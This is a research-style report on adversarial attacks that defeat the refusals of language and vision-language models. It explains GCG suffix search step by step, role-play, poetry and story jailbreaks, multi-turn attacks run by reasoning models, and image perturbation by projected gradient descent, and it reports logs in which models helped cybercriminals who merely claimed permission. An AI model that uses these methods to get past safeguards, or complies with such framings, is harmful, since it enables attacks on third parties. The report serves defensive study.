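# Adversarial attacks that make language and vision models produce harmful or misleading content, and the part played by opacity

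## What is an adversarial attack, and what does opacity mean?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI model behave in a way its makers did not intend, using a specially made text or image called an *adversarial input*. A successful attack on a classifier, a model that sorts photographs into categories, produces a wrong label. A successful attack on a generative model, which writes text or makes pictures, can produce dangerous instructions or a false summary of a document. Computer scientists call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning.

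People inside and outside the industry often put part of the blame on opacity. Nobody can fully explain how these models arrive at their outputs, and the companies that build them keep much private. The complaint is plausible, but "opacity" covers several things, some of which may help defenders.

### How the models work

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

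$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A refusal and a harmful answer are both possible replies, each with a probability that depends on the wording of the prompt.

Those probabilities come from training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes training in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge quantity of internet text and picks up facts and skills, including some its developer would rather it lacked. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a much smaller set of good answers. People then compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Developers teach refusals in these later stages, but what the model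 learned earlier does not necessarily go away, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers may try to recover it. Many developers therefore add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that screens requests or outputs and can block them.

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it needs an *encoder*, a component that turns an image into lists of numbers that the rest of the model can use. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a design in which each type of input has its own encoder, a fusion step combines the resulting numbers, and a decoder generates the output. Developers often use an encoder that was already trained on images alone, and it keeps its existing weaknesses, so noise that fools an ordinary image classifier can fool the encoder too. In an image generator, a text encoder turns a description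 into numbers, and the generator produces a picture from them.

### The attack as a search problem

Much of the technical literature writes an attack as an optimisation problem. Take a model $F$, an ordinary input $x$ and a change $\delta$, the *perturbation*. Let $L$ be a loss, a number that is small when the model's output is close to the one the attacker wants. In the form that Jain and colleagues give, simplified here to a single input, the attacker looks for

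$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; L\big(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

An attacker with a target output looks for the change, no bigger than $\epsilon$, that brings the model's output closest to that target. An attacker who would settle for any wrong answer instead maximises the output's distance from the correct one. In a jailbreak, the attacker maximises the probability that the output contains forbidden content.

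The expression $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and the choice of $p$ decides what "small" means. With $p=\infty$, the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel, so the attacker makes many tiny changes. With $p=0$, it applies to the number of pixels changed, so the attacker may change a few of them completely. With $p=2$, it applies to the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The limit is usually meant to keep a person from noticing the change.

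The formula fits text less well. Pixel values can be changed almost continuously, but an attacker working with text has to replace or add whole tokens, which a reader can see. Invisibility also matters little when the attacker is the person typing, since there is nobody to hide from. Some text attacks instead require the prompt to stay statistically close to natural language.

### From spam filters to chatbots

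The idea is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to 1988 work by Kearns and Li, and to two 2004 papers on defeating the simple classifiers in spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method that year.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a neural network give it a label of their choosing. They altered randomly chosen photographs so slightly that the difference was hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the period, labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich. Random noise is much less effective. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable,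 but it got every digit wrong after designed changes about one-sixteenth as large.

They also found that a change computed against one network often fooled another, even one with a different design or different training data, an effect known as *transfer*. In the digit tests, examples made against one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% on the others, depending on the pair.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search cheap. A network's gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and standard training software computes it quickly. Their fast gradient sign method nudges every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction does the most damage:

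$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $J$ is the training loss for the correct label $y$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known example, a picture of a panda that the network labels "gibbon" after the attack. The attack changed each pixel by 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

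On handwritten digits, the method used a far larger budget of 0.25, which still left the digits readable, and drove one type of network to an error rate of 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. When Goodfellow and colleagues added correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training, the error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. They attributed the vulnerability to such networks being nearly linear, which is one of several competing explanations.

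Two years later, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported that a single small perturbation can change a classifier's label for most natural images, and that it carries over well between networks. An attacker can compute it once and add it to any image. The equivalent for language models is the *universal jailbreak*, one technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole category. Theorists still study attacks on image models, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

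*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) follows the field from classifiers to vision-language models. The formula stays nearly the same, but the output is now a written reply, which is harder to assess than a label that is either right or wrong. A reply can be harmful in thousands of wordings, half harmful, or too garbled to be useful, so somebody has to judge whether the attack worked, and every attack success rate for a generative model depends on that judgement.

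### What the attacker wants, and who the attacker is

Harmful output is content that the model should refuse to produce, such as instructions for making a weapon, while misleading output is content that is false. Output can easily be one without the other, since dangerous instructions are most harmful when they are accurate, and a false product recommendation may contain nothing that refusal training would catch. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish the two. They use *misuse enablement* for getting round restrictions on harmful content, and *integrity violation* for making a system produce wrong output that serves the attacker. Their examples of the second include false summaries and the suppression of particular sources. A jailbreak that yields fake news articles arguably belongs to both groups, while errors that a model makes with no attacker involved belong to neither.

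In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and wants content that the model's safeguards are meant to prevent. In *prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing instructions to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list.

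Injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data together in a single sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from an outsider as a command.

These terms are used inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison complained in a March 2024 post that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, while the NIST taxonomy has a category of "direct" prompt injection in which the user is the attacker. The techniques also overlap, because planted text can contain a jailbreak. Who is attacking whom still affects the response, because a company can ban a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but banning a user who is the victim of an injection would not help.

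### What the attacker can see

With *white-box access*, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, which the fast gradient sign method requires. With *black-box access*, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a chatbot can. Some cases fall in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Definitions of these categories vary. Zhang and colleagues classify attacks that query the target as grey-box, because the answers reveal information, and reserve "black-box" for attackers who develop their attacks entirely on other models. The NIST taxonomy calls both kinds black-box, so counts from different surveys are not directly comparable.

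Attackers without access to a model's weights are at a disadvantage, though often a modest one. Against an image classifier, they can estimate how to change the pixels by querying the model repeatedly, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also build the attack on a model whose weights are public and rely on it transferring to the target. Of the 65 studies of multimodal models that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access and 16 assumed white-box access.

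White-box tests remain useful to defenders because they show how well a system resists the best-informed attacker. A fair test of a defence also needs an *adaptive attack*, whose designer knows the defence and tries to get around it. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that did well against weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

### Three senses of opacity

A model has *opaque internals* when nobody can fully explain why it did what it did, even with access to all its weights. Szegedy and colleagues wrote about "uninterpretable solutions" as early as 2013. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that a researcher can see every simulated neuron, every connection and which neurons respond to a question, yet the structure still looks like nonsense. Interpretability research tries to make sense of it.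 The field had a hopeful start, then a discouraging period in 2024 and 2025, when methods that had worked on toy models failed on real ones.

The degree of opacity in this sense is also changing. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that most neurons in large language models each represent one central concept. In a preliminary audit of one model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of units had one main function. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judged this good and important work, but saw no sign in it that interpretability will soon be solved.

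*Withheld access* is a developer's policy of keeping a model's weights, filters or training data from outsiders, while its own staff can inspect them. *Undisclosed flaws* are weaknesses and test results that somebody knows about but has not made public. Either can occur without the other. A company could release a model's weights without disclosing a jailbreak it had found, or withhold the weights and publish every test.

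This report tests the claim that opacity makes adversarial flaws harder to detect and fix. The clearest statement of the claim, which concerns opaque internals, is in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argues that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks and that developers can discover one only empirically. If they could look inside the model, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". This is a hope about future tools, and supporting it would require evidence that people who can read a model's internals find or fix flaws that people without such tools miss.

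A transparent model can still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with one visible weight per pixel, which is about as transparent as a classifier gets. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They knew exactly why, because the most damaging perturbation follows the signs of the weights. Understanding the flaw made it easy to find but did not remove it. In deep networks, attackers can use gradients to find flaws even though nobody understands the network. However, a digit classifier from 2014 is very different from a chatbot and has no representation of harmfulness for anyone to locate.

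Withheld access needs different evidence, because secrecy hinders both attackers and independent testers. Vassilev and colleagues write that limiting public information may make attacks harder but can also restrict good uses. It would help to compare what outsiders find with and without the weights, and who benefits. For undisclosed flaws, the evidence has to show whether reports reach someone who can repair the model, and whether publication speeds up the repair or spreads the attack. Results about one sense of opacity do not carry over to another. For example, if a company released its model's weights, outsiders would gain white-box access, but the model's internals would still be just as hard to understand.

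## How do text prompts defeat a language model's refusals?

Someone who can only send text to a language model has two broad ways to get past its refusals. In a computed attack, a program searches for a string of tokens, usually one that looks like gibberish, that makes a refusal unlikely. In an ordinary-language attack, a person or another model words the request so that the target complies, for example as a poem or over a long conversation.

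### The greedy coordinate gradient method

The best-known computed attack is the greedy coordinate gradient method, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker adds a suffix, a short run of extra tokens, to the harmful request. A program then changes the suffix one token at a time until the model complies.

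The program needs a number to improve. The probability of a harmful answer seems the natural choice, but there are many possible harmful answers, and the attacker would have to write one out in advance. Zou and colleagues aimed only at the opening of the reply, a phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. If $x$ is the whole prompt, suffix included, and $y^*$ is the desired opening of $H$ tokens, the loss is

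$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log P(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to open with exactly those words, and it grows as they become less likely. The method works because each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts by agreeing will probably go on to the harmful content. The opening has to restate the request because otherwise the suffix might get the model to agree by cancelling the request and asking for something harmless.

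Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* that most of the difficulty lies in that first word. The search became much more efficient when they optimised the first token alone before the rest of the opening.

The number of possible suffixes is enormous. Zou and colleagues mainly attacked two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A suffix of 20 tokens can therefore take $32{,}000^{20}$ forms, or about $10^{90}$. An attacker cannot nudge a token along the gradient like a pixel, but the gradient still gives an estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change after a swap. That estimate extrapolates in a straight line from the current token to a completely different one, so it is often wrong. GCG uses it only to rank the candidates, and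 then tests some of them properly. Each step goes like this:

1. The program computes the gradient and shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions. That leaves 5,120 single swaps out of 640,000.
2. It picks 512 of these at random.
3. It runs the model on each of the 512 altered prompts and measures the true loss.
4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

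Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, testing about 256,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. An earlier method called AutoPrompt also ranks swaps by gradient, but it picks one position before testing any swaps. With the same number of tests per step, GCG got Vicuna to produce an exact harmful string chosen in advance in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. The search takes a moderate amount of computing. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports an average of 12 hours per suffix on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

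A suffix computed for one request may not work on another. To make a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses and gradients for several requests and looks for swaps that help with all of them. It starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on the current ones, because starting with all of them gave worse results. The program can also add up losses over several models, to help the suffix transfer to models outside the search. Zou and colleagues used up to four models, two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model.

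### What GCG achieved, and how the results have aged

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2 chat, both 7-billion-parameter models. Oddly, suffixes each optimised for one request worked only 56% of the time on Llama 2.

They then sent suffixes computed on open models to commercial ones whose weights they had never seen, using 388 requests:

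| Target | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is for an attacker who tries a handful of suffixes in turn. The PaLM 2 figures are also inflated, because that model got eight attempts at each reply and one harmful reply was enough. Some figures elsewhere in the paper differ slightly from the table, such as 53.6% for GPT-4. The suffixes may have transferred so well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. A longer search did not always improve transfer. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined as the suffix became too specialised to the models it was computed on.

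All of these targets date from 2023, so the table is best read as a historical record. Later work also found transfer to be much less dependable. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested suffixes across 13 open models and got inconsistent results, which depended heavily on how developers had trained each model. Models that had only learned to imitate good answers refused many harmful requests, but a suffix easily overcame those refusals. Models that had also learned from comparisons between answers were extremely hard to break, even when the search for a suffix ran on the model itself.

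In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) computed 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 requests. Many suffixes worked on some requests and hardly any on others, and some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on different ones. Suffixes computed on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen 2.5, the easier of the two to break, than Qwen's did to Llama. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analysed more than 1,000 suffixes on Google's Gemma 2. Most worked on over 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. So universal suffixes exist for some models, but a typical GCG run does not produce one.

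Published success rates differ widely even for attacks on the same model. Liu and colleagues report a 19.5% success rate for ordinary GCG on the Llama 2 chat model, while the original paper reports 84%. They used a different set of requests and had a trained classifier judge the replies. Their own version of the search doubled the rate to 39.0%.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the replies are judged. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attack on a small Qwen model in two ways. A keyword test, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 93.3%. When GPT-4o classified the replies as harmful or not, the rate was 62.6%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a newer and larger open model from OpenAI, GPT-4o classified only 4.0% of replies as harmful, though the rate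 was 12.3% for requests to write harmful code. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to search. But they tested only 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the number tested in the original GCG attack, so the low rate may be due as much to the short search as to the model's robustness.

*Claudini* (2026) gives a reason to be wary of low figures like this one. More than 30 published methods now build on GCG, and the researchers gave 33 existing methods to an AI coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. In each of 100 rounds, the agent tried to design a better search algorithm, programmed it and tested it. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety classifier from OpenAI, and an attack succeeded if the classifier labelled a harmful message as safe. On 40 requests the agent had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear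 weapons, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time and the agent's best method 80%.

The agent also developed algorithms on a task with no harmful content, forcing small models to output random tokens. One of these algorithms then achieved a 100% success rate at prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter model specifically trained to resist it, compared with 82% for the best older method. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known techniques, and agents without the library of earlier methods did far worse. Still, a developer who had tested either model with only the older algorithms would have thought it safer than it was.

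All of these searches need white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the target. Many attackers skip the search and write a better prompt.

### Role-play, poems and stories

Zou and colleagues found that wording matters even when a prompt includes one of their suffixes. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds per request rewording the readable part of the prompt, and nearly every request then succeeded.

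The most familiar jailbreak in ordinary language is role-play, in which the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules. The "Do Anything Now" prompts that spread among early ChatGPT users are an example. Other users claim a good reason for asking or describe the request as hypothetical. All of these methods require only a chat window.

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether poetic form alone can defeat a model's refusals. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful request on a subject such as weapons or hacking, and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

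The twenty poems were written by people trying to break the models, so they may have worked because they were good jailbreaks, not because they were in verse. The second experiment is more informative because it has a control. The researchers took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, turn each one into verse using fixed instructions. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 8.08% for the plain requests to 43.07% for the verse.

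The effect varied widely by developer. Rates rose from 9.90% to 72.04% for DeepSeek's models, from 1.76% to 8.71% for OpenAI's, and from 2.11% to 5.24% for Anthropic's. Bisconti and colleagues say the vulnerability was present in every system they tested, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on verse, with its rate falling from 2.27% to 0.60%.

Within some model families, the smaller models were safer. Of the 1,200 requests in verse, 1.47% succeeded against GPT-5 nano, 3.73% against GPT-5 mini and 6.14% against GPT-5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may not understand the metaphor well enough to find the request inside it. If so, part of its apparent safety is a failure to understand. They have not tested this, and the three sizes of Gemini 2.5 hardly differed. They also do not know which feature of a poem gets past a model's refusals, whether metre, metaphor or odd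 vocabulary. They found the flaw using only prompts and could not explain it, which illustrates how opaque the models' internals are.

The percentages also depend on what counts as unsafe. A reply counted as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even if it gave no usable instructions, so the 43% is not the share of replies that would have helped a criminal. The benchmark also covers a wide range of harms, including defamation and unqualified professional advice. Three language models, all among the 25 being tested, judged the replies by majority vote. People checked a sample of the judgments and mostly agreed with them.

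Much the same team followed this up with stories. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk tales containing harmful material and asked 26 models for a literary analysis of the plot. They report that the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time. Models that had coped well with poetry did worse on the tales. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, failed on 10% of the handwritten poems but about a third of the tales.

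This result is harder to interpret than the one on poetry. One table's caption attributes the 71.3% to the ten best-performing prompts, while the text reports it as the average for the whole study. The stories also contain the beginnings of a harmful procedure, which the model reconstructs and elaborates. A model that expands on an attacker's material has failed to refuse, but it has probably revealed less than one that answers from scratch.

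### Conversations, and models that attack other models

An attacker can also spread the request over several messages, starting with something innocent and escalating. This takes patience and some skill at persuasion, but language models can now do it too. Early model-written attacks repeatedly refined a single prompt. In newer ones, the attacking model holds a full conversation, and the target responds with all the earlier messages in its context.

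Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) studied conversational attacks in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*. They used four reasoning models as attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B). Reasoning models work through a problem in a hidden scratchpad before replying. Each attacker received a harmful goal and instructions on persuasion and handling refusals, then talked to each of nine target models for ten turns without further human help. The 70 goals produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored each reply from 0 to 5 for harm and gave the top score only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also among the targets.

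The headline "overall jailbreak success rate" of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one reply received the top score, with any attacker and any target. Each goal was tried in 36 conversations, with 360 replies in total, and only one reply had to succeed, so the figure gives little indication of how a single conversation is likely to go. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey first posted in 2024 and since updated, repeats the 97.14% as a success rate without explaining this.

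A goal counted as achieved if any of the four attackers managed it. By that measure, attacks succeeded on 90% of the goals against DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% against GPT-4o, 34.29% against OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.86%, or two goals out of 70, against Claude 4 Sonnet. The share of individual replies with the top score was much lower, ranging from 2.31% for drugs and substance abuse to 7.89% for cybercrime.

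The success rate of *AB jailbreaking* also depends on how it is counted. In this hybrid attack, a model writes several versions of a request and a program then adds a computed suffix. Across five older open models, at least one version worked for 93% of requests, but only 55.7% of the individual versions worked. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry for free, and the lower one when a company bans accounts after a few attempts.

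As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the same requests directly to the target models. Average harm scores were below 0.6 out of 5 for every model, so the conversation was clearly what led the targets to produce harmful content. They then used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a random subset of the goals. Only four of 900 replies got the top score, and they concluded that reasoning is essential to the attack.

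That seems too strong for a test of one model, and reasoning was not enough for success. Qwen3 235B is also a reasoning model, but it achieved only 12.86% of the goals, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1. It repeatedly revealed its plans to the target, and it sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The attacking models also did not appear to succeed when given only a brief instruction to jailbreak the target, and they mostly used persuasive techniques that their instructions had suggested. Hagendorff and colleagues could not check whether all the harmful answers were correct.

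Even so, the setup was simple, and attackers may soon not need a large model. The same survey describes "investigator" models with only a billion parameters, which researchers trained by reinforcement learning to find effective prompts. These prompts overcame the refusals of much larger models.

Newer models are still vulnerable to attacks in long conversations. For *Proprietary Problems* (2026), the networking and security company Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so a developer who tests only single prompts could misjudge which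 model is safest. Cisco proposes a manual review for any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

### What attackers type in practice

Laboratory attacks show what is possible, but for a long time there was little evidence of what criminals do. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group provided some in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini that attackers had accidentally left exposed. The attackers ranged from beginners to experts and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

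In the logs, Cisco Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and it found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Attackers said they owned the equipment they were attacking, or that the work was part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The models usually accepted these claims without proof. Some attackers split a job across several sessions so that no single request looked alarming, and one group built a platform that described all its tasks in neutral words.

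When a model did object, it often did so too late. One person with little programming knowledge asked for help with a tool for flooding servers with traffic, supposedly to test his own network's defences. The model built the basic tool and began refusing only later, as signs accumulated that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

In another case, a man wanted to email tens of millions of addresses. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but withdrew its objection after he said that the addresses belonged to former users of his own website. It also offered an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal.

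These logs cannot show how often attacks succeed, because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. More skilful attackers might use subtler methods and also delete their logs. Nearly all the requests concern software, where the same task can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the target. Security testers, for example, need to break into systems. Claiming to have permission might not help someone asking how to make a nerve agent, because few people could have an innocent reason to ask. But for cybercrime, at least, the attackers in the logs had little need for the methods that researchers study most.

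### Telling an attack from an ordinary request

Computed suffixes have an obvious weakness, which is that they do not look like language. A defender can measure this with *perplexity*, a score for how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Ordinary sentences score low because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, while a string of unrelated tokens scores very high. Hagendorff and colleagues note that such filters easily detect meaningless suffixes. An attacker can make the search penalize unnatural text, but that rules out most of the suffixes it could otherwise use.

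Perplexity filters do little to detect persuasive prose, which is fluent by design. Poems are more unusual, but a filter strict enough to stop them would also block harmless poems. A defender has to judge what the user is requesting, and in a gradual attack each message may be unobjectionable on its own. Checking the whole conversation helps, but not if the attacker spreads the work over separate sessions, as some attackers in the Talos logs did.

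Claims of permission are harder still, because an honest network owner and a criminal can type exactly the same sentence. Interpretability tools might show that a model has recognised a request as an attack on a server, but not who owns the server. To establish ownership, the company would have to check something outside the conversation, such as the user's identity or proof that they own the server.

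## How can an altered image make a model write harmful text?

Most leading chatbots accept pictures as well as text, which gives an attacker another way around their refusals. In one attack, a program adjusts the colours of a picture, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, until the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. In another, the attacker visibly writes or draws the harmful request in the picture for the model to read.

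### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

In a typical open vision-language model, a small component called a *projector* converts the image encoder's output into the form that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the converted picture and the typed prompt as a single sequence. The converted picture isn't limited to the fixed vocabulary of typed tokens, so it can take values that no word has.

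An attacker with white-box access can use gradients more reliably on images than on text. GCG's gradient estimates are often wrong because every swap replaces a whole token, but a colour value can change by a single step out of 255, and the gradient is usually accurate over such a small change. For this reason, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, judged adversarial images far easier to create than adversarial text.

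An image can also be altered in many more ways than a text suffix. A picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values. Even if each value may move by at most 8 steps, one photograph has about $10^{185{,}000}$ possible versions, compared with about $10^{90}$ possible GCG suffixes. Searching them blindly would be hopeless, but the gradient shows which way to move every value at once.

Jain and colleagues also write that safety training is commonly strongest for text, so a model may be less likely to refuse a harmful request that arrives in another form, such as a picture. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) reported that harmless-looking pictures could defeat text-only safety training in several models. The researchers computed those pictures with access only to the encoder.

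### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to compute such a picture is projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. Suppose the attacker lets each colour value change by at most 8/255, a common limit in research on image classifiers. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker picks a target text, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, and the program then works like this:

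1. It starts from an ordinary photograph.
2. It gives the model the picture and a prompt, and computes the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target text.
3. It works backwards through the language model, the projector and the encoder to find out, for every colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. It moves every value one step (1/255) in the direction that lowers the loss.
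5. It enforces the limits. Any value more than 8 steps from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and so does any value below 0 or above 255.
6. It returns to step 2, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

If $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ rounds, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the correction in step 5, each round computes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

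If the gradient keeps pushing the red value down, the value reaches 112 after eight rounds. A ninth round would lower it to 111, but the projection returns it to 112. If the gradient later changes direction, the value rises again. The fast gradient sign method makes the whole allowed change in one step, using a gradient that is accurate only near the starting point. Small steps let the program recompute the gradient along the way, so it usually finds a much more effective picture.

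Many jailbreak studies set loose limits, or none, on how much the image can be altered, because the user is the attacker and the change doesn't need to be invisible. The same procedure can make a model describe a picture falsely if the target text is different.

### The first results, in 2023

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, attacked MiniGPT-4, an open model that adds an encoder to Vicuna. Their target texts were 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. They ran 5,000 rounds of projected gradient descent to find a single picture that made these sentences more likely:

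$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log P(y_i \mid x)$$

None of the 66 sentences answers a request. Yet when the researchers paired the picture with 40 harmful instructions, the model became more willing to comply in general. They sampled ten replies to each instruction and checked by hand whether each was harmful. The table gives the percentage that were.

| Kind of request | Ordinary picture | Picture altered by up to 16/255 | Picture altered without limit | Computed text instead |
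|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The rows on disinformation and on violence and crime are the surprising ones, because the 66 sentences contained no examples of either. Qi and colleagues compare the effect to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input without changing its weights. Here the new task was to behave like a model without safeguards.

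MiniGPT-4's safeguards were already weak. It complied with about half the requests for disinformation or criminal help when shown an ordinary picture. The comparison with text is also weaker than it looks. The text attack took about 12 times as much computing as the picture attack, but it used the AutoPrompt search, which GCG soon outperformed. Qi and colleagues warned that better text searches might narrow the gap.

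Carlini and colleagues tested that possibility more directly. They let two text-search programs change up to 30 tokens to try to make a model produce chosen toxic words. The better program succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but in at most 8% on Vicuna. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, they built test cases on GPT-2 that they knew, from brute force, had a working input. The better program solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure on Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was safe.

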